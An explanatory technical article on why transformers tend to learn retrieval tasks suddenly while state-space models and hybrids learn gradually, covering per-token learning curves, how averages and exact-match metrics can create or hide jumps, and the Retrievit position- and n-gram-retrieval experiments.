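# Sudden and gradual learning in transformers and state-space models, and what per-token learning curves show

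## Background: learning curves, transformers and state-space models

A learning curve plots a measure of a model's performance, such as its error or its share of correct answers, against the amount of training. Two neural networks of the same size can learn the same task along differently shaped curves. A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, often stays at the level of random guessing for a long time and then solves the task within a short stretch of training. A state-space model, which keeps information about earlier input in a running memory, tends to start improving sooner but improve more gradually. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 151 to 167 million parameters to report a given token's position in a sequence. The state-space models began to improve after about 2 million examples. The transformer stayed at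 chance until about 7 million, then solved the task almost at once, before the state-space models did.

A per-token learning curve shows this difference in more detail because it follows each token or position separately instead of averaging them. Most direct comparisons use small models and artificial tasks, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds for large models trained on ordinary text.

### Loss, accuracy and the chance level

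A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it is

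`loss = −ln p`

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers average it over many predictions. A prediction with p = 1 costs nothing, p = 0.5 costs 0.69, and p = 0.01 costs 4.61.

A model that spreads its probability evenly over V possible answers has p = 1/V, and therefore a loss of ln V. This is the chance-level loss, which one can calculate in advance for an artificial task. Pantazopoulos and colleagues calculated a value of ln 200, or 5.30, for their task, which has 200 possible answers. Each answer also ends with an end-of-sequence token, identical in every example, which any model soon predicts with near certainty. This brings the average loss over the two tokens to half of 5.30, or 2.65. The training loss of all their models settled near that value before falling further.

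The vocabulary held 200 tokens for the input and another 200 for the positions. Spreading probability evenly over all 400 would give an average loss of 3.00, so a model at 2.65 must have learned that the answer is always a position token, but it has no information about which one.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and random guessing on the same task scores 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5% to 10%, the loss on that answer drops from 5.30 to 2.30, but accuracy stays the same as long as some wrong answer is more probable. Accuracy is even coarser when answers are longer. In a second task, Pantazopoulos and colleagues asked for three tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 30 and counted an answer as correct only if all three were right. Random guessing succeeds once in 27,000 tries on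 that task, and a model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, would score only 51%.

### Attention and the recurrent state

Transformers and state-space models are both stacks of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and outputs an updated one. The two designs differ in how they move information between tokens.

A transformer uses attention. From each token's vector, the layer computes three new vectors, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of the current token t with the keys of all tokens up to and including t, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

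`y_t = Σ w_ts v_s  (over all s ≤ t),  with w_ts proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)`

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. When one weight is close to 1, the operation amounts to looking up a single earlier token, however far back it is. For example, token 3 is as directly accessible from token 200 as token 199 is. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Because each token has direct access to every earlier one, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, and a model generating text has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory.

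A state-space model (SSM) has no such store. It keeps a state h and updates it token by token. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, give the basic form, which apart from a term that passes the current input straight to the output is

`h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t`

`y_t = C_t h_t`

The vector x_t is the input at token t. The matrix A_t determines how much of the old state survives, B_t what the current token adds to it, and C_t what the layer reads out. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again shows what has become of an earlier token s by the time the model reaches token t:

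`y_t = Σ C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1) B_s x_s  (over all s ≤ t)`

Like attention, this is a weighted sum over past tokens, but the weight on token s is a product with one factor for each token between s and the current one. If each factor shrinks the signal to 0.99 of its size, 13% of it remains after 200 tokens. If each shrinks it to 0.9, almost nothing remains.

The state has a fixed size, so memory use stays constant as the text gets longer, and total computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. But the layer cannot go back to an earlier token, so any information needed to answer a later question must already be in the state. Okpekpe and Orvieto cite a result by Jelassi and colleagues that the state size a model needs to copy a random string grows linearly with the string's length.

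For short sequences, though, the state has ample capacity. The order of 200 shuffled tokens takes about 1,250 bits to specify, while the smallest Mamba model in the *Retrievit* comparison had a state of at least 16,000 numbers in each of its 24 layers. Limited capacity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why such a model learns slowly. The model also has to learn a way to write tokens into the state that keeps them distinct, and a matching way to read them out.

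In earlier SSMs, the matrices A, B and C were the same at every step, so a filler word and a name entered the state by the same rule and faded at the same rate. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes all three from the current input, so a Mamba layer can learn to write one token strongly into the state and ignore the next. Its successor, Mamba2, keeps this principle but uses a more efficient computation, which allows a larger state.

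### Position encodings and hybrid models

Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the weighted sum that a single attention operation computes, so most transformers add information about position. The standard method is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, the rotation they share cancels out, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

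Some transformers omit the positional encoding, an option called NoPE. They can still learn about order because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token can draw on one token and the second on two, and later layers can use this difference to work out position. An SSM needs no positional encoding because its recurrence processes tokens in order. On the three-token retrieval task, Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that transformers with RoPE learned from less data than SSMs did, but transformers without RoPE needed about as much data as the SSMs. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict the shape or timing of its learning curve.

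A hybrid model combines attention layers with state-space (SSM) layers. In the interleaved form, an attention layer follows every few SSM layers; Pantazopoulos and colleagues tried between one and four. In the two-stream form, both kinds process the same input in parallel and a learned gate mixes their outputs. Both forms are meant to let SSM layers keep a running summary of the text with little compute, while a few attention layers recover details that the summary has lost.

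### Associative recall and the induction head

Much of the research on these differences uses a task called associative recall. The model receives a sequence of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return the value that belongs to it. (These keys and values are tokens, and have nothing to do with the key and value vectors of attention.) Okpekpe and Orvieto give this example:

`A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2`

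If the next token is C, the correct answer is 7. The pairs change from one example to the next, and a token that is a key in one sequence may be a value in another. A model therefore cannot store the answers in its parameters and has to take them from the sequence. A harder variant, multi-query associative recall, has a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and requires several values, such as 7, 6 and 2 for C, A and D. The task is artificial, but ordinary text requires similar recall, for instance when a name from the first page of a story returns on the tenth. Scores on the task also correlate with performance in language modelling.

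The task is awkward for an SSM because the key comes last. When the SSM processes the pair C 7, no earlier token indicates that this pair will be needed, so the state has to hold all six pairs. A transformer can look up the right pair after the key arrives, because it still has access to the earlier tokens.

In transformers, a circuit called the induction head carries out this search. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that the head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable. The paper formally defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and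 its output must raise the probability of that token.

The mechanism takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies the identity of the previous token into each token's vector. In the recall example, the vector for 7 then also contains the information that C came before it. When C appears again, the second head's query matches that information, so the head attends to 7 and copies it to the output. Neither head helps with recall until the other exists, because the second head matches on information that the first one copies. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one, and found that they form during a short phase early in training.

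### Plateaus, transitions and the training axis

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the measured loss or accuracy barely changes. A transition is the short stretch in which performance moves from one plateau to a better one. How short a transition looks depends partly on the scale of the horizontal axis. Every million examples take up the same width on a linear axis, while every tenfold increase takes up the same width on a logarithmic one. The range from 10,000 to 100,000 examples is therefore as wide on a logarithmic axis as the range from 1 million to 10 million.

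The training runs in *Retrievit* lasted 20 million examples, in batches of 64. The table shows how much of the axis different parts of such a run would fill. The logarithmic axis starts at the first batch.

| Stretch of training (examples) | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 2 million | 10% | 82% |
| 2 million to 7 million | 25% | 10% |
| 100,000 to 1.1 million | 5% | 19% |
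| 7 million to 8 million | 5% | 1% |
| 2 million to 20 million | 90% | 18% |

A logarithmic training axis makes late changes look steeper, because the slope on it is the slope on a linear axis multiplied by the amount of training so far (up to a constant). Two equal rises that each take a million examples look equally steep on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one the early rise looks gradual and the late one looks abrupt. Even the slow climb of an SSM from 2 million examples to the end of the run would shrink to the last fifth of the plot, and a reader could mistake it for a jump after a long plateau.

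Linear axes suit questions about training compute, since each additional example takes about the same amount, while logarithmic axes suit comparisons between runs of very different lengths. Some comparisons hold on both axes. If a transformer's loss fell between 7 and 8 million examples while an SSM's fell between 2 and 20 million, the transformer's fall would be narrower on either axis, because its range lies entirely inside the SSM's. Claims that a single curve is "sudden", without a comparison, are much weaker because they can depend on the choice of axis.

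### Recurrent layers in current models

By late 2026 several prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, combined attention with state-space or closely related recurrent layers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a recurrent layer named Kimi Delta Attention. According to SGLang, a software project for running language models, K3 has 69 of these layers and 24 attention layers. The recurrent state takes about 54 megabytes per request on each processor regardless of text length, while the attention layers add 27 kilobytes per token. If all 93 layers used attention, they would add 105 kilobytes per token. K3 also has no position encodings, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits them from every layer. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and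 Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, believes it is the same base model with further training. On November 30 the research institute Ai2 released five small hybrids of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, 20% of their layers are full attention and 80% are Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that clears out what its state holds under a key before writing a new value there. Ai2 also published 1,707 snapshots from the training of these models, enough for outside researchers to draw their own learning curves.

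## How per-token learning curves are made, and what an average hides

To draw a learning curve, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and run each one on the same test questions. For per-token curves, they split the average score in four different ways, which can reveal different things.

### Four kinds of per-token curve

When a task asks about a particular place in the input, researchers can plot accuracy by queried position. In position retrieval, for example, the model must report where a given token stood. Pantazopoulos and colleagues grouped the test questions for this task by the correct position and calculated accuracy separately for each of the 200 positions. Such curves show which parts of the input a model can retrieve at a given stage of training, and whether it learns all of them at the same time.

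When the answer has several tokens, researchers can plot accuracy by answer position. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. The model learned the copy early, while its overall loss was still on a plateau. A model that copies the first number and guesses the other 15 outputs would score about 12% on average, and you couldn't tell from that average alone that one output is always right.

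These curves can also show the order in which a model learns the parts of an answer. In one experiment in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a transformer learned to add four numbers below 1,000, writing the units digit of the sum first. The higher digits improved before the units digit, even though the units digit is the only one that needs no carry. Later in training, the error on the units digit fell below the error on the tens digit.

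Learning curves for each answer position depend on how the researchers generate the answer. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Without it, the model continues from its own output, and one early mistake can make all the later tokens wrong. Later positions may then look unlearned even though the model would get them right after a correct start. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used teacher forcing to measure data efficiency on their three-token task, while the addition experiment in *Shattered Compositionality* let the model continue from its own digits.

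For ordinary text, researchers can plot loss by context position, which is the average loss over all tokens at the same position in their texts. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues measured this benefit as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. If the two losses are 2.5 and 2.9, the score is −0.4. An improvement that lowers both losses equally leaves the score unchanged, so it isolates the gain from the 450 extra tokens. The score doesn't show which words benefit, because the 500th token differs from text to text.

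The most detailed curve follows the loss of one token in one text across checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues recorded this loss for 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and reduced the 10,000 numbers to two coordinates to compare the training paths of different models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and used its centre as the token's learning time.

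Single-token curves can show tokens whose loss rises while the average falls. *Rho-1* (2024) describes further training of a language model with about a billion parameters on mathematical web pages, with a checkpoint after every billion tokens. On a validation set of about 320,000 tokens, the loss rose for 12% of them even though the average loss fell. Single-token curves are noisy, however, because nothing averages out the fluctuations. Even among tokens whose loss stayed high or low throughout, many varied a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

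### What an average can hide

A mean learning curve can rise smoothly even when a model learns each position suddenly. Suppose a model has to learn 200 positions, and its accuracy on each one rises from 0% to 100% within 0.1 million training examples. If all 200 rises happen together at 7 million examples, the mean jumps just as quickly. If they are instead spread evenly from 2 million to 18 million examples, a new one begins every 80,000 examples, and the mean rises in a nearly straight line, by 6.25 percentage points per million examples. The jump is 160 times steeper than this line, although each position's curve has the same shape in both cases.

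A sudden rise in the mean is more informative than a gradual one. Accuracy on one position can rise by at most 100 points, so if the mean rises by 90 points within 0.1 million examples, at least 90% of the positions must have improved in that stretch.

The level of the mean is ambiguous too. A mean accuracy of 50% can come from a model that always gets 100 positions right and the other 100 wrong, or from a model that gets each of the 200 right half the time. A larger test set would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise. To tell the two models apart, one has to plot accuracy separately for each position.

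Psychologists met this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. *Slow or sudden*, an article on animal learning, recounts that Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers had to study each animal individually, and that Estes returned to the problem in the 1950s. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrated it by simulating 50 learners, each of whom jumped from near chance to near-perfect accuracy at a different time. Their average accuracy rose gradually, a pattern none of them followed.

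The remedy, which Smith and Ell credit to Hayes, is to line up the learners by when each one reached a criterion before averaging their curves. In the simulation, this "backward learning curve" recovered the jump. Wang and colleagues similarly line up tokens by learning time before comparing the shapes of their curves.

But lining up curves can also create a jump. Suppose a learner answers 75% of questions correctly throughout. A researcher tests this learner in blocks of six questions and takes the first block with at least five correct answers as the moment of learning. Every earlier block then has four or fewer correct answers. Those blocks average 59% and the chosen block averages 89%, a 30-point step that comes entirely from how the block was chosen. Smith and Ell checked for this effect by simulating 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the criterion was met. They concluded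 that it explained almost none of the 41-point jump they had seen in human volunteers, who went from about 55% to 96%. Small steps measured with few questions are much more suspect.

A per-token curve is itself an average, usually over many test examples. For example, the curve for one digit of a sum mixes cases where the model has to carry a 1 with cases where it does not. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports separate training losses for the two cases, and the loss without a carry fell faster.

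That split requires knowing in advance which cases to separate. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups automatically. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps. When they grouped tokens with similar loss curves, the groups largely matched the digit positions, but no group had more than about 51% carry cases. They then divided each change in a token's loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters. For a direction b, the contribution between two checkpoints is approximately

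`(gradient of the token's loss · b) × (change in the parameters · b)`

plus a correction for curvature. Grouping tokens by these partial curves produced a group with 97% carry cases. About 36% of the groups also had their main step after the average loss had flattened out. So even a single token's loss can be the sum of several steps at different times. The method needs frequent checkpoints and expensive calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it only to small models.

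Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examines how language models learn to match verbs to their subjects when another noun comes between them, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Some transitions greatly improved performance on one subset of sentences and made it much worse on another, but the overall score showed little sign of either change.

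Averaging over training runs has a similar effect. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models got larger, the share of high-accuracy runs grew gradually, so mean accuracy over all runs rose fairly smoothly. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed.

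### How a metric can create a jump

Many benchmarks give credit only for a fully correct answer, as in the three-token retrieval task. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, exact-match accuracy is p^k. The table shows the effect for ten-token answers.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) |
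|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. A model that improves steadily per token therefore appears to make little progress and then improve suddenly. This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. With p = 0.8, exact-match accuracy would be 80% if every token in the wrong answers were wrong, and zero if every answer contained at least one wrong token.

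This calculation became prominent in a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance stays near random up to some scale, then rises well above random. The debate is about models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model, but the arithmetic of p^k is the same in both cases.

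Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. They tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives full credit if the correct option is the most probable one and no credit otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed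 only that some of the reported jumps were artefacts, not that real jumps are impossible.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the argument fails on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticises the score used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total range of results by a typical difference in results between neighbouring model sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the leap from 20% to 90%.

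Other researchers found thresholds even with continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only at that point. Performance then climbed gradually, so these results are better evidence for a delayed start than for a sudden leap. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports emergence on MMLU and on a common-sense test, with both continuous and discontinuous metrics.

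Continuous metrics can be misleading too. Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options. The score improved even before the threshold, but it was still worse than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can approach 0.75 from above just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about which answers are right.

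Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously as the model does. Their runs still formed two clusters. They also found two clusters on MMLU when they took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, and trained it further. The choice of metric therefore explains some jumps, but not all. To tell which jumps come from the metric, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy from hard questions, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

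The metric argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly and shows how a score derived from it can jump, so it cannot explain a plateau that also appears in the loss. In the position-retrieval experiment, the transformer's training loss stayed at the chance level before falling steeply. Only one token of each answer is hard to predict, so there is practically no p^k effect either. If the probability of the correct position had merely doubled, from 0.5% to 1%, the loss on that token would have dropped by ln 2, or 0.69. The average over the position and the end-of-sequence token would have dropped from 2.65 to 2.30, which is easy to see on a plot.

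A flat average loss can hide progress on a few positions. Solving one position out of 200 lowers the two-token average by only 0.013, while solving 20 lowers it by 0.27. A flat average also doesn't rule out changes inside the model that haven't yet affected its predictions.

### Sampling error and resolution

Splitting a test set leaves fewer questions for each point on the plot. Pantazopoulos and colleagues evaluated their models on 100,000 examples, or about 500 for each of the 200 positions. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

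`√(p(1 − p)/n)`

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions, compared with 0.16 points for the mean over all 100,000. For 500 questions, it falls to about 1 point at 95% accuracy and 0.3 points at the chance level of 0.5%, where a model gets two or three questions right by luck.

These errors are small compared with a rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy, but they matter when comparing neighbouring positions. If the true accuracy were exactly 50% at all 200 positions, the lowest and highest measured values would typically be around 44% and 56%, so a single position that stands out by 5 points is no evidence of a real difference. Averaging ten neighbouring positions cuts the standard error to 0.7 points but blurs any sharp boundary between them.

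Tests with long answers need far more questions. At 50% accuracy per token, a model gets a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,000 tries, so its score on a 500-question test will more often than not be exactly zero. The spacing of checkpoints is a separate limit. If a step begins and ends between two checkpoints, adding test questions can't reveal its shape.

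## The position-retrieval experiment: a late jump and an early, slow spread

In the position-retrieval experiment, Pantazopoulos and colleagues also trained hybrids and checked which positions each model learned first. The SSMs improved early at the two ends of the sequence but did not solve the task within the training budget.

### The task and the models

Each example consists of the same 200 tokens in random order, followed by one of those tokens as the query. The model has to output the query's position in the sequence. If the sequence begins with K, D and W and the query is W, the answer is the token that stands for position 3. Position tokens never occur in the sequence, so the model has to find the query and translate its location into a position token rather than copy the answer. Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose the task because it resembles problems in vision and robotics, such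 as finding the button that an instruction describes and giving its screen coordinates.

The task is well suited to per-token curves. Every sequence contains every token exactly once and the query is one of those tokens chosen at random, so all positions are equally common as answers and a token's identity gives no clue to its position. If a model learns some positions before others, the cause must be the model and its training, not the data.

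All the models represent each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers and need roughly the same computation, about 30 billion operations for a sequence of 100 tokens. The parameter counts in the table leave out the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each vocabulary item), and the ranges cover different versions of the SSM layers.

| Model | Layers | Layers with attention | Parameters (millions) |
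|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 12 | 151 |
| Mamba | 24 | 0 | 160–167 |
| Mamba2 | 24 | 0 | 152–155 |
| Interleaved hybrid, 1 SSM layer per attention layer | 16 | 8 | 151–154 |
| Interleaved hybrid, 2 SSM layers per attention layer | 18 | 6 | 152–155 |
| Interleaved hybrid, 3 SSM layers per attention layer | 20 | 5 | 158–162 |
| Interleaved hybrid, 4 SSM layers per attention layer | 20 | 4 | 152–157 |
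| Two-stream hybrid | 8 | 8 | 151–154 |

The transformer came in two versions, one with rotary position encoding and one with no position encoding. The pure SSMs came in three state sizes (16, 32 and 64), while the hybrids used only the smallest.

Training stopped when a model reached 95% accuracy on validation examples, or after 20 million training examples. Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained each model nine times, once for each combination of three random seeds and three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001). The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, rose during the first 10% of the schedule and then fell along a cosine curve. Only errors in the answer counted towards the loss.

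### What a partial solution does to the loss

Guessing among all 200 positions gives a loss of 2.65, averaged over the position token and the easy end-of-sequence token.

Now suppose a model has learned 20 positions perfectly, say the first ten and the last ten, and nothing about the other 180. When the query comes from one of the 20, the loss is zero. When it doesn't, the model can at least rule those 20 out and spread its probability over the remaining 180. Its expected loss and accuracy are

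`loss = ½ × (20/200 × 0 + 180/200 × ln 180) = ½ × 0.9 × 5.19 = 2.34`

`accuracy = 20/200 + 180/200 × 1/180 = 10.5%`

If the model did not rule out the 20 positions, the loss would be slightly higher, at 2.38. Either way, learning a tenth of the positions lowers the loss slightly but visibly below the plateau.

But the size of the dip doesn't show what the model has learned. A model could also learn roughly where every token is without learning any exact position. The table compares the two kinds of partial learning, assuming the model spreads its probability evenly over the positions it can't rule out.

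| What the model has learned | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the position | 2.65 | 0.5% |
| 20 positions exactly, nothing about the other 180 | 2.34 | 10.5% |
| Which half of the sequence each token is in | 2.30 | 1% |
| 100 positions exactly, nothing about the other 100 | 1.15 | 50.5% |
| Which block of ten positions each token is in | 1.15 | 10% |
| 180 positions exactly, nothing about the other 20 | 0.15 | 90.5% |

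A loss of 1.15 can occur with an accuracy of 50.5% or 10%, so it helps to plot accuracy alongside the loss. The last row also shows that the 95% threshold is demanding, since a model that had mastered all but 20 positions in the middle would still not count as having solved the task.

### An early start and a late finish

The pure SSMs left the 2.65 plateau after about 2 million examples, but none reached 95% accuracy within 20 million, even with the largest state. The transformer with rotary encoding left the plateau after about 7 million examples and reached 95% accuracy at around the same point.

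The SSMs were ahead for about the first 5 million examples. A researcher who stopped all the runs at that point would have seen the SSMs clearly improving and the transformer still at chance, and might have concluded that the transformer could not learn the task.

The learning rate was still rising during the first 2 million examples, so the SSMs may have started to improve when they did partly because the updates had become large enough. The transformer's wait is harder to explain this way. It lasted another 5 million examples, by the end of which a standard cosine schedule would still have had the learning rate at about 80% of its peak. The same schedule would have reduced it to about 18% of its peak by 15 million examples, which makes it harder for a slow learner to catch up late in the run. The SSMs' failure to finish is therefore a result about this training set-up, and Okpekpe and Orvieto's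 experiments suggest that other learning rates or a wider, shallower Mamba might do better.

### Which positions come first

The per-position plots show one model from each family, namely the transformer with rotary encoding, a Mamba2 model and an interleaved hybrid. In the transformer, accuracy rose at all 200 positions at almost the same time. Mamba2 could already answer queries about the beginning and end of the sequence after 10% of its training, and it then gradually learned the positions in between.

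The horizontal axes of these plots differ because each covers that model's own training run. A tenth of the SSMs' 20-million-example run is 2 million examples, which matches the point where their losses left the plateau. A tenth of the transformer's run is about 0.7 million examples. The comparison still holds at equal amounts of training, because the transformer's loss was still at chance at 2 million examples.

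These plots show that different positions improve at different times, which helps explain why the SSM's average improves so slowly. Early in training, Mamba2 could answer some queries reliably and most others hardly at all, much like the example with 20 known positions.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compare this pattern to the serial position effect in human memory, in which people who have just heard a list recall its beginning and end better than its middle. The resemblance is loose, because the human effect is about what a person remembers from one list, while the SSM result is about the order in which a model learns a skill over millions of lists.

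An earlier experiment found a similar order in larger models. Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues introduced the position task in *Shaking Up VLMs* (2024) to find out why Mamba-based models were worse than transformers at locating objects in images. They further trained two language models with 1.4 billion parameters, the transformer Pythia and a Mamba model, on sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. On the longest sequences, Pythia again learned all positions evenly. Mamba learned the end first, then the beginning and finally the middle, and did not reach 95% accuracy.

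Pythia, however, learned the task in only about 10% of the training run, or roughly 0.5 million examples, compared with 7 million for the small transformer trained from random parameters. This is plausibly because Pythia had already learned to look up earlier tokens while training on ordinary text. The long plateau may therefore be typical of models that have to learn retrieval from scratch, whereas Mamba's uneven learning order appears with or without pretraining.

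*Shaking Up VLMs* also reports a version of the task with the query at the start. In this version, Mamba passed 95% on 200-token sequences within the first half of the run. With the query already in its state, a recurrent model only has to detect one token and store its position. Pythia was still faster, again taking about 10% of the run.

### Hybrids and the transformer without position encoding

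The hybrids needed about 12 million examples to reach 95% accuracy, 5 million more than the transformer with rotary encoding. Like the SSMs, they started to improve early. More frequent attention layers brought them closer to the transformer's speed.

The ratio of SSM to attention layers also changed the shape of the curves. When the two alternated one to one, the hybrid soon learned to answer queries about the end of the sequence, and its accuracy at the other positions later rose steeply, as in the transformer. With two, three or four SSM layers per attention layer, the per-position curves looked more like those of a pure SSM.

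It's unclear whether the share of attention layers or their number is responsible, because the design changed both. The one-to-one hybrid has 8 attention layers out of 16, while the four-to-one hybrid has 4 out of 20. State size is unlikely to have given the hybrids an advantage. Pantazopoulos and colleagues deliberately compared hybrids with the smallest state to SSMs with states up to four times as large, and the hybrids still learned the task while the SSMs did not.

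Each layer of the two-stream hybrid has a gate that multiplies the attention output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model begins training as a pure SSM and brings in attention only as α moves away from zero. The gates became active in all layers during the middle of training, but later stayed active only in the deeper ones.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues then put the gate on the SSM stream instead, so that the model began as a pure transformer. This version learned faster than the original and almost as fast as the transformer with rotary encoding. The difference apparently depends on which stream is active at the start and which has to pass through the gate. It is unlikely to come from what the models could compute in principle, since both versions contain the same two kinds of layer. The per-position curves of the reversed version still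 resembled those of the other hybrids.

The order of the layers may also matter. All the interleaved hybrids in the experiment place SSM layers before the first attention layer. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* that every arrangement of attention and recurrent layers can solve some task with fewer resources than any other arrangement of the same depth.

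In one of their examples, the input is a list of tokens, then the index of one of them, then a long stretch of blanks, after which the model must output the indexed token. The attention layer can attend only to about as many previous tokens as the list contains. If the attention layer comes first, it can retrieve the right token as soon as the index arrives, and the recurrent layer has to carry only that token to the end. If the recurrent layer comes first, it has to store nearly the whole list, because the index arrives after it. Attention in the position-retrieval experiment could reach the entire sequence, so the proof does not apply directly. The experiment did not include hybrids that begin with attention, which might have learned at a different speed.

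The transformer without position encoding also needed about 12 million examples, so removing the encoding slowed learning as much as replacing the transformer with a hybrid did. This makes sense for a task about positions, but missing position information can't explain why the hybrids were slow, because their attention layers used rotary encoding. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect the hybrids were slow because SSM layers lead a model to give neighbouring positions similar representations.

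### N-gram retrieval, where hybrids learn fastest

The ranking differed on the three-token retrieval task, which Pantazopoulos and colleagues call n-gram retrieval. The model receives a string of up to 100 tokens, then a pair of neighbouring tokens from that string. It has to output the three tokens that followed the pair. If the string contains Q F B A X and the pair is Q F, the answer is B A X.

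| | N-gram retrieval | Position retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Hybrids, especially with Mamba2 | Transformer with rotary encoding |
| In between | Transformer with rotary encoding | Hybrids and transformer without position encoding |
| Slowest | SSMs and transformer without position encoding | SSMs (95% not reached) |

Hybrids reached 95% accuracy on n-gram retrieval with about a tenth of the data that pure SSMs needed. Even hybrids with only one attention layer after every four SSM layers performed much better than a pure SSM, and those with more frequent attention learned faster than the transformer. A larger state helped the SSMs, but not enough to match the transformer with rotary encoding.

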